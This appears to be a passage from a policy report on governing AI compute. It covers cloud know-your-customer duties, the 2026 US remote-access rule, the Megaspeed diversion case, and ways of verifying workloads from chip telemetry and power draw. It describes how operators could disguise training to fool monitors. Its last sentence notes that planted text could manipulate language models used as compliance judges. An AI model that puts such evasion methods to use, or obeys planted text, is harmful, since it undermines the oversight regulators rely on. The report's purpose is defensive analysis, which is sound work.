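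US export law now also depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. That can differ from the nationality of the firm's beneficial owners, as when Chinese citizens own a firm but run it from Singapore. Journalists describe such firms differently. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) calls Megaspeed, the alleged customer in the Super Micro case, a Singapore company, while *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) calls it a Chinese one.

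### How a know-your-customer scheme works

When Egan and Heim wrote their proposal, no American cloud provider had a duty to verify who its customers were before giving them access to advanced AI chips. They adapted the know-your-customer (KYC) duties that banks have under money-laundering law. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The provider collects the customer's registration papers, the names of its directors, and the identity and nationality of its beneficial owners, and checks them against government registries. It also asks in general terms what the compute is for.
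2. These checks apply only to customers whose total use will pass a threshold in FLOP. The provider works out the total from the chip-hours it bills, with warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.
3. The provider keeps records of the large requests it has granted or refused, and watches for use that does not fit the stated purpose.
4. It reports customers who match a high-risk profile to the government. Warning signs include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.
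5. It cuts off anyone who reaches the threshold without completing the checks, and the government can order it to suspend a customer who breaks the rules.

For example, an H100 running at its 16-bit peak performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 2.8 million chip-hours. A customer with 2,000 H100s would set off the 50 per cent warning after 29 days and the 80 per cent warning after 47, and would reach the threshold after 58. This method overstates the size of a training run because real runs are slower than the peak and, as Egan and Heim note, developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final run. The error does little harm if crossing the threshold only starts an identity check, but it would matter much more under a rule that banned the run.

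Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of compute used for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have met it in 2023. They expected most customers to be far below or far above the threshold, which would keep the scheme cheap. Banks' know-your-customer duties cover far more customers, and American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022.

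*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for cloud providers. As securers, they protect models and data centers from theft and attack. As record keepers, they tell governments who uses large amounts of compute. As verifiers, they check whether customers' activities comply with the rules, and as enforcers, they restrict or end access. Providers' billing and access systems already equip them for record keeping and enforcement. Verification is harder because providers promise their customers privacy. Some sell "confidential computing", which prevents the provider from seeing a customer's data. These providers can classify the work only from outward signs such as chip-hours and networking.

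### Proposals that did not become law

In January 2021, an executive order told the US Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American providers of rented computing to verify their foreign customers, as a defence against cyberattacks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the rule three years later in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have covered all rented computing, not just large orders of AI chips, so it affected many more companies than Egan and Heim's scheme. In its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the industry group i2Coalition pointed out that most of its members were small or medium-sized businesses. A firm that rents out cheap web servers earns little from each customer, so an identity check takes up a larger share of its earnings. BIS had not issued a final rule when the administration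 changed in January 2025, and none appears to have followed.

Congress has worked on a different problem, BIS's authority over rental. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control remote access by foreign persons as it controls exports, where it finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. In the House debate, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga argued that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

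The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. It does not seem to be among the three chip measures headed for the annual defence bill, which Chow's July report lists as the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act.

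IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. That could help an honest provider that suspects a tenant, but a provider that prefers not to know about misuse would have nothing to report.

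### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS did not wait for the Senate before issuing its rule of November 19, 2026, which attaches the licence duty to the chips instead of the rental contract. The duty depends on the supplier's "knowledge" that a data center will provide "significant" compute to companies from China or another listed country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (about 758 H100s).

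Morrison Foerster describes the total as applying to the data center, which suggests that the chips of all its Chinese customers count together. The rule also combines the totals of "linked" data centers, which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with 500 H100s for Chinese customers at each of two sites would exceed the limit only if the sites were linked.

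This is a limit on capacity at any one time, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold is a cumulative total, so a customer can cross either one without crossing the other. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for two years at 40 per cent of their peak would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations without crossing BIS's limit. One that rented 10,000 for a single day would cross it while performing only about 3 × 10^23. A capacity limit is easier to apply, because a supplier can compare it with the size of an order before any work begins, but a customer can do more computation without crossing it by renting for longer.

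The duty also covers changes of use. If a data center imports chips to serve Malaysian banks and later reassigns them to Chinese tenants above the limit, that change can require a licence. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid this requirement, because BIS has removed the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. The rule's text, which Johnson quotes, in effect imposes a know-your-customer (KYC) duty by requiring data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct or indirect ownership by persons in the listed countries. But a supplier that asks sensible questions and receives well-forged answers does not have knowledge. The Remote Access Security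 Act would set a lower standard, because its definition of remote access includes access on a "negligent" basis, but it would not change the standard for criminal liability.

Data centers that were already providing significant compute to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". As that wording shows, BIS can stop the next delivery of chips to a foreign data center, but it can't shut the data center down.

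The rule separately requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, whoever the tenants are. The stated reason is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The exemption for American buyers depends on monthly reports, according to Stan. Other buyers must apply for a licence, which gives BIS a chance to ask about tenants before the chips arrive, as it already does when considering licences for H200-class chips for China.

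### Objections to the rule

Morrison Foerster expects industry to comment on the threshold and on how linked sites are added up. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. An operator with several sites has to decide whether they count as one, and may have to move its Chinese customers onto separate equipment. The firm also objects that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies. Those assertions could matter a great deal to operators who relied on BIS's published opinions when they built the data centers.

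Others question where the rule came from. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This is not evidence that the rule is sound or unsound, but BIS will have to interpret and enforce definitions it did not draft.

An exemption for recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, creates a more practical difficulty because these systems run on the same chips as language models. An ownership check can establish that a tenant is a Chinese social media company, but not whether it is ranking videos or training a language model. Applying the exemption therefore requires knowing what the chips compute as well as who is renting them.

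Egan and Heim raised a broader objection in 2023, when a bill in Congress proposed to bar China from using controlled chips through the cloud. They argued that under a blanket ban, American providers would lose business, Chinese companies would turn to their own chips or other suppliers, and the United States would no longer see what those companies were doing. The November rule is milder because it exempts small customers and allows licences for large ones. How far the objection applies will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

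### Is renting easier to govern than selling?

Egan and Heim think that renting out compute allows more control over its use than exporting chips. An exporter can't take a chip back or control what its buyer does with it, whereas a cloud provider supplies compute hour by hour. The argument holds only if the provider can measure each customer's use, cut the customer off and find out who the customer is, and if regulators can make the provider do these things.

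The safest of these assumptions is that providers can measure usage, because they have to measure it to bill customers. If a customer rents through a front, the provider still measures the usage correctly but records it under the wrong name. Splitting usage across accounts is a bigger problem, because each account's measurement can be correct without anyone adding up the total. In banking, the law eventually made this kind of splitting a crime in itself. A single provider can look for accounts that share payment details or staff. To find a customer with accounts at several providers, competitors would have to share information, which American antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies learn which names appear on both their customer lists without revealing the rest. It would find a customer who used the same name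 with both providers, but it would miss one who used two shell companies unless the providers also compared beneficial owners and had identified them correctly.

Splitting an order among providers also makes training harder. Developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections, and orders of that size usually involve talks with a sales team. But splitting is becoming easier as training methods need less bandwidth. A Chinese company could openly rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and stay below BIS's limit at every one. If it managed to train across all ten at 40 per cent of peak performance, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in six weeks. BIS might argue that training across the data centers had linked them, but each provider would see only its own part of the run.

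Cutting off a customer's access is easier than recovering smuggled chips, but it stops only future computation. If a front customer rents 10,000 H100s and the provider discovers the deception after two months, the customer may already have trained and downloaded a model. The people behind the front can also return under another name. Suspension works best when the provider becomes suspicious early in a long run, so usage warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold would be worth having even for customers who have passed the identity check.

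Identifying the customer remains the weakest point. Egan and Heim hoped that a new requirement for American companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury would make it easier to find out who owns shell companies. The requirement took effect in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The test for beneficial ownership also has gaps. If five investors each hold a fifth of a company, none reaches the 25 per cent threshold, and the provider has to judge who exercises "substantial control". Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could investigate large customers itself, which is feasible as long as there are few of them.

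Providers' cooperation with regulators depends partly on money. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a customer renting 1,000 H100s pays about $17.5 million a year, so the provider has good reason not to investigate that customer too closely. American banks neglected their reporting duties for more than a decade when regulators did not enforce them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers.

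Foreign providers are harder to supervise. Most cloud providers were still in the United States in 2023, according to Egan and Heim, but they warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who wanted privacy would move to countries with looser rules. They proposed an international body like the one that sets anti-money-laundering standards. The November rule relies on pressure instead. Stan reports that the United States may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence rules or Entity List designations. This will most affect providers that need more American chips, and least affect those that already have enough or were set up to serve a single hidden customer. Supervising providers also does not reach companies that run their own chips.

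An enforcer who knows about a violation can stop it more easily if the chips are rented, but discovering it may be harder. If a shell company passes smuggled chips to someone else, an inspector can find that they are missing from the place where the register lists them. That check doesn't detect a shell company renting chips for someone else, because the chips stay where they are registered.

### Why location checks miss a hidden tenant

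Suppose the 1,000 H100s in the earlier example are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A landmark in Singapore pings one of them and gets a signed reply within 1 ms, so the chip is at most 150 km away, which is consistent with the register. The engineers in Shanghai don't affect the delay, because the chip signs the reply itself. Any other check on the chip's location, including a visit, would also give the same result wherever its users are. The Chip Security Act would not change this, because its mechanisms are meant to detect diverted chips, and these chips have not moved.

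Pinging the customer's computer would not help either. The engineers could log in through an ordinary server rented in Singapore, and the ping would then locate that server. The provider would also see the server's internet address instead of theirs. Egan and Heim list an address in a country of concern, or large data flows to and from one, among the warning signs a provider might look for. Either could prompt an inquiry, but a careful tenant can avoid showing such an address, and an honest multinational may well have such data flows.

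### What a chip feature could add

Attestation can't reveal who is paying for a chip, but a chip feature could help regulators check what the provider reports. If each chip counted its operations and regularly signed the total, a regulator could compare the sum with the provider's billing records. A provider that had hidden a tenant with 1,000 H100s would have to explain about 8.8 million chip-hours a year that didn't appear on any invoice. This would be most useful abroad, where regulators often can't inspect the provider's accounts. But the provider could still attribute the hours to a front customer or to its own research, and the totals would then match.

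A more ambitious design would tie the chips to approved tenants. A regulator or its agent would check a customer's identity and issue it a cryptographic credential, and the chips would run large jobs only if they were signed with that credential. A reseller could then sublet chips only by involving the regulator or lending out its own credential. Signed usage records could also include the credential's number, so that a regulator could add up one customer's work across several providers. However, the credential would be only as reliable as the identity check, because a front company that passed it could sign jobs for its hidden owner without the chips detecting this.

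Chip features could help most with suspending access. If chips needed regular licences to keep working, the issuer could withhold licences when a foreign provider refused to cut off a prohibited tenant. BIS would no longer have to wait to act until the provider needed its next delivery. This might also stop the work of innocent tenants on the same machines, unless the licences were specific to each customer.

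## Compute owned outside the major cloud providers

Customer checks work only if the company renting out the compute is independent of the user and has something to lose by breaking the rules. Amazon and Microsoft meet both conditions because they have many other customers and large businesses that a regulator can penalise. But a good deal of AI compute belongs to owners who don't rent it out, or to rental firms with little to lose.

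### Four kinds of owner

An AI company that runs its own cluster has no cloud provider to check it. At the end of 2025, xAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in two data centers near Memphis, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, but Google's AI lab trains on Google's own chips, and Meta has no cloud business. Companies that own this much compute are easy to find and have a lot to lose, so a regulator can impose duties on them directly, but it still lacks an outside party who might notice a false report.

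A small or new rental firm is a provider, but it may not be independent of its customer. There are at least dozens of neoclouds. The largest, CoreWeave, had about 852,000 H100-equivalents and publishes detailed accounts. By contrast, a firm set up to serve one customer, perhaps with that customer's money, has no reputation to protect, and its owners can dissolve it.

A state-owned site may belong to the same government that is supposed to enforce the rule. "Sovereign AI", Nvidia's name for projects that serve a government's national interests, made up about 15 per cent of the company's data-center revenue in 2025. According to Epoch AI, companies appear to own most of these projects, so that figure overstates state ownership.

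Universities and ordinary companies also have no provider to check them, and many have no staff who follow compute rules. A few own a lot of compute, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, but most have far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into larger contracts. Such purchases matter for export controls, but they hardly matter for a cap on training, because 56 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would need about 14 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

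### How much compute has no known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from Epoch AI's data that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They attribute 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some known and some not.

These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is lower, because one newer chip can equal two or more H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share of the 20.2 million total, plus the compute owned by xAI and CoreWeave, comes to 15.7 million H100-equivalents.

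Epoch AI estimated total sales rather than tracing individual chips. It used company accounts and analysts' reports to work out the large owners' shares and put the rest under "Other", so any mistake about a large owner changes that remainder. According to Epoch AI, outdated figures for Oracle inflated "Other" by about 1 million H100-equivalents until April 2026.

An untraced chip is one that researchers could not assign to an owner from public information, and its owner may not be hiding it. "Other" includes neoclouds that advertise for customers, American national laboratories and companies that bought servers to keep their data private. Some of the chips may still be with server makers, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for.

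Some of the untraced compute is probably hidden, though. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI assumes none of these came from the largest customers' purchases. If they all came from the 3.36 million H100-equivalents under "Other", they made up about a fifth of that category, with a range of 9 to 48 per cent.

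All these totals are now out of date. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about a tenth of the total stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes newer estimates of the compute that the five largest AI developers use, whoever owns it. These estimates are more relevant to a training cap, but they don't cover smaller owners.

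### The Megaspeed case

The rental firm that has drawn the most suspicion is Megaspeed of Singapore. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the firm was called 7Road International until March 2023, and that Bloomberg has described it as a Chinese gaming company's spinoff that became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Thairath Online says that Bloomberg took these figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, and that Megaspeed rented chips to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, as US rules then allowed.

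Reuters later reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in deals in 2024 and 2025. This total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions as well as purchases (The Straits Times, *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals*, 2026). About $3.6 billion of it is deposits involving an Alibaba subsidiary (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, 2026).

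The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice described the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments do not allege that Megaspeed diverted any particular chips.

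The main evidence that chips are missing comes from journalists. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, about 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Crypto News Navigator, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, said Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, although Blackwell chips made up more than half of the imports.

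The two counts are hard to reconcile. If at least half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells, no more than 68,000 were older models, so the count of 86,000 must have included at least 18,000 Blackwells. Nvidia may have counted at different times, or the import figure may be too low. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in under three days at 40 per cent of peak, but it does not rule out that Megaspeed diverted none. Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware.

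On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies, including the Alibaba subsidiary, to the Entity List. American suppliers now need a licence to sell to them, which BIS will normally refuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the listing rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any occurred. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026) reports that four government departments had wanted the listing for months.

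Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. On November 12, it announced that it had hired an American law firm to inventory its chips. As of December 1, the authorities had not established an export-control violation, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*.

### What each check could have shown, and when

If Nvidia and its server makers had checked Megaspeed thoroughly in 2023, they could have found its Chinese origins and recent changes of ownership before the largest orders. Looking up its directors would not have been enough, because Alice Huang's directorship ended in November 2023, according to Liang, yet US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. A search for beneficial owners might not have found Alibaba either, because its known link to Megaspeed was through financing and rentals.

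A know-your-customer duty on cloud providers would have required Megaspeed to check its own customers. If Megaspeed had reported honestly, it would have named Alibaba as a customer, and that disclosure would matter more now, under the new remote-access rule. Customer checks could not have shown whether all the chips stayed in Megaspeed's data centers.

An inspection could have revealed missing chips. If 50,000 of 136,000 were missing, a random sample of ten serial numbers from a complete list would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. BIS inspected a Malaysian site in late 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the New York Times, but most of the Blackwells arrived in the first half of 2025, so that visit was too early to find them missing. The June 2025 check was better timed, although the Commerce Department had asked for Nvidia's sales records only a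 month earlier, and neither department has published a count of what the agents found.

Location pings could have signaled a problem without a site visit. If chips could stay in storage for no more than 90 days, any missing Blackwells would have been overdue for a ping by about September 2025, some three months before Bloomberg reported the gap. The pings would not have shown where the chips that failed to ping were, or who was using the others.

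The Commerce Department was already investigating in 2024, so it didn't need any of these checks to become suspicious, but with them it could have learned sooner how many chips to look for. Better detection can't make up for long enforcement delays, though. Another batch of chips reached Megaspeed in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company, and the blacklisting took another year.

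### Registration and licences

A registration duty would require anyone who owns more than a certain amount of compute to tell a regulator what they have and where it is. It would apply to all four kinds of owner because it does not depend on a cloud provider. The law would have to define ownership, which can be shared. For example, outside investors own part of a data center that Epoch AI attributes to xAI. The simplest solution would be to require the site's operator to register the chips and name the other owners.

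Licensing goes further by requiring owners to get permission to operate a cluster above a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in several treaty proposals. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would require a licence above 10^17 operations per second, or about 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would require one above 10^18. Another proposal would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s.

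The threshold determines how many clusters the regulator has to oversee. The 3.36 million H100-equivalents under "Other" could make up at most 3,360 clusters of 1,000 or more, but as many as 33,600 of 100 or more and 210,000 of 16 or more. A higher threshold exempts most universities, but it also makes evasion easier. A cluster just under 1,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten months, while one just under 100 would need about eight years.

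### Duties on the chipmaker

Nvidia's chips supply most of the world's AI compute, so Nvidia comes closest to being a seller common to all these owners. A law could require it to record who finally receives each chip, inspect large buyers and stop supplying those that can't account for their purchases. But Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through intermediaries, so it would have to get serial numbers and final buyers' names from them and refuse to supply those that didn't cooperate. Megaspeed's November 2025 delivery suggests that a "no sell" list is not enough, though the chips may have come from earlier orders.

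Nvidia also loses revenue when it turns a buyer away. After the Megaspeed case became public, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia knew its client, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The case became a scandal partly because of a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang. Even without such a relationship, a regulator would need to audit Nvidia's checks on its buyers. Requiring Nvidia to make those checks would also not cover Huawei's chips or those that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

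### Chips that report whoever owns them

A chip can regularly sign a report of its identity and location whether it is in a neocloud, a ministry or a university. Nvidia's new tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds would cover a company like Megaspeed but not xAI, a government laboratory or a car maker. Extending the requirement to all buyers would be fairly easy for newer chips, which already support the tracking software.

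The benefit of on-chip reporting would vary by owner. A university could meet its reporting duty with little paperwork. There is little doubt about where the chips in xAI's data centers are, so a regulator would care more about what they compute. A government that owns its data center could stop the chips from reporting.

### Does registration catch only the compliant?

One objection to registration is that smugglers will not register their chips, so the requirement would burden honest universities and companies while the chips that matter most remained unregistered.

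This objection is weaker if the regulator doesn't have to rely on owners' declarations alone. If sellers also have to report each chip they sell, the regulator can look for buyers who have not registered theirs. Under such a rule, Megaspeed would have had to account for all 136,000 chips. If it had registered only 86,000, the sellers' reports would have revealed the other 50,000. If it had registered them all, inspectors could have asked to see a random sample. If the chips were in storage, Megaspeed could have cleared itself by showing them to inspectors.

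Registration would also make a violation easier to prove, because BIS could penalise an owner for failing to account for its chips without having to show that they had reached China. Honest registrations would leave fewer untraced chips to investigate. But comparing registrations with sellers' records works only where those records exist and the regulator can obtain them.

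## Verifying what declared chips are computing

Registration, pings and inspections can confirm who owns a cluster's chips and where they are, but not what the chips are computing. Enforcing a cap on training requires that information, and the operator can easily misstate it.

A workload claim is an operator's statement about what certain chips did in a certain period. More specific claims are harder to check. An operator may claim only that its chips stayed below a given amount of compute, or it may claim that they did inference (running a finished model) and no training. It may also name the model, its training data or the safety tests it passed. Any of these claims can be true and still leave out other work, so the verifier also has to look for undeclared jobs.

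### How much compute

For a small cluster, counting chips is enough to rule out a large run. In 30 days, 1,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak can perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations, so they can't have completed a run of 10^25. Inspectors can count the chips an operator owns, and a provider's bills show the chip-hours for rented chips. But 10,000 H100s could pass 10^25 operations in 12 days, so for a cluster that size the verifier also needs to know how much of their capacity the chips used.

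Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power use is weak evidence of whether an operator is cheating. Every operation takes energy, but the amount depends on the number format, the numbers themselves and the chip's clock speed, all of which the operator controls. On an A100, their measurements ranged from 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 32-bit operation to 0.79 per 8-bit operation on zeros.

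They calculate β, the most hidden work that a power reading can't rule out, as a fraction of the chip's capacity for declared work. In simplified form:

β = the smaller of S / (r × C) and (1 − h) × γ

S is the power a cheater can use without making the total look suspicious, r is the least energy a hidden operation can use, and C is the chip's peak speed for declared work. In the second term, which covers time, h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and γ is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden work's number format.

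If declared 16-bit work uses 42 per cent of an A100's capacity, its honest power draw could fall anywhere within a range of about 143 watts, and the chip's overhead varies by another 41. A cheat who keeps both at the low end has 184 watts to spare for hidden work. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that is enough for 3.6 × 10^14 hidden 8-bit operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak. The time limit gives the same figure, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones and can use the remaining 58 per cent of the time.

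This is a worst case that real schedules may never reach. In a test by Kimpson and colleagues, a cheating run hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity while using the same energy as an honest one. Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would lower the worst case to 34 per cent, but only if the verifier also knew the clock speed, which no deployable method reveals. They reached 6 per cent only by also assuming that the hidden work resembled two particular language-model computations and that the chip's overhead stayed within a narrower range.

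On-chip metering, with the signed operation counts discussed earlier, would be more direct. Today's chips report power and utilisation to the operator's software, but a verifier would need tamper-resistant readings and attested monitoring firmware, which do not yet exist.

### Training or inference

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether readings Nvidia chips already provide can reveal training. They recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. A classifier that sorted half-minute stretches of this data into training and other work was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It mistook about 3 per cent of the other work for training. At a site where 10,000 chips ran only inference, that would mean about 300 false flags at any moment, so an enforcer would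 have to look for flags that persist or cover many chips.

Over five rounds, the researchers then devised 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier in response. When tested on families it had not seen before, the best classifier detected at least 90 per cent of the training in 15 of the 20. It detected only 43 per cent of the hardest to catch, diluted low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to an existing model in short bursts between stretches of inference. When disguised training was spread over several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of it. That is encouraging for a cap on large runs, which need thousands of chips, although the tests used no more than eight at once.

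A cloud provider could use this classifier on its tenants because it controls the software that reads the chips. An owner under inspection also controls that software, so it could replay old inference readings during a training run. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari would need chips that protect the readings from tampering, sign them together with a fresh random number, and attest the monitoring software.

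An external sensor does not rely on the owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training stands out mainly because power dips briefly when the chip updates the model's weights. Diluted LoRA was again detected least often, at 48 to 88 per cent, until they added a rule based on this dip, which raised detection to at least 98 per cent. The four disguises they tried reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

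These classifiers learn from examples of training, so a new disguise may fool them. The alternative is to record the permitted work and flag anything that looks different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests this on one H200 with a small language model. The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the periods containing training, including five kinds of disguised training it had never seen. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip remains uncertain.

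The operator has the best chance to cheat while the verifier is recording the permitted work. Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the check's alarm threshold. The check then missed one kind of disguised training completely, without raising more false alarms. It still caught ordinary training, so a verifier who tested it only with ordinary training would have thought it was working. The verifier would therefore have to supervise the recordings and also test the check with disguised training.

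### One meter for a whole facility

Fitting a probe to every chip would be a large job at a site with 10,000 of them. A meter on the building's power supply can cover them all because training, unlike inference, makes the power use of many chips rise and fall together. The chips compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strong each rhythm is in each piece, and looks for one that persists from piece to piece while changing only slowly. It allows for change because real runs speed up and slow down. In simulations, a simpler test for a fixed rhythm caught 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 per cent when the rhythm varied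 moderately. The new detector caught at least 96 per cent however much the rhythm varied, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Hourly electricity data would be too coarse. At that resolution, training resembles a large, fairly steady industrial load, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of data centers' effects on power systems.

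Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective. Its strongest form hid 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but when the researchers combined the evidence over a whole day, they still caught 87 per cent of such runs, with false alarms on about 0.1 per cent of days of honest use. In an experiment with a small model, training the model equally well while hiding the rhythm this way also took 93 per cent more compute. The extra compute would deter a developer short of chips, but perhaps not a government determined to get around a treaty.

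Nobody has yet tested the detector on a real multi-chip facility, and the simulations assumed that one job used 90 per cent of the site's computing power. The operator could install batteries that smooth out the rhythm without slowing the training. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents, also has a regular rhythm. If a site is allowed to carry out small training runs, the detector can't distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one, because it measures the rhythm and not the size of the job.

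### Which model, data and tests

Power readings can't identify a model. For that, the verifier needs a record of the work and a way to repeat some of it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety non-profit, describes a system for two governments that distrust each other's hardware:

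1. Network taps on the cables into and out of a group of servers compute a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives only the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the data and a list of the work they represent.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own data center.
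4. Three groups of machines, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes and re-run the computation.
5. If all three agree, the system releases a short result in a format that both sides accepted beforehand.

An operator that can't produce the data fails the check. If the re-run gives a different output, the operator may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the parties need an agreed way to find out which.

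Re-running a computation can give slightly different outputs even when the operator has reported it honestly, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the chip model, the exact weights, the software, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. The verifier could then reproduce the same rounding. A demonstration worked on a four-billion-parameter model, but its software is not yet efficient.

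To check a claim about training data, the verifier would repeat sampled training steps with the declared data and see whether they produce the declared weights. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to detect code and data that an operator designed to pass a partial re-run. Safety tests are easier to check, since a verifier who has identified the model can run the tests on it. To check compliance with a rule against certain uses, someone must also judge what the outputs mean. Cankaya suggests that language models could do much of this judging, although a cheating operator could plant text that manipulates them.

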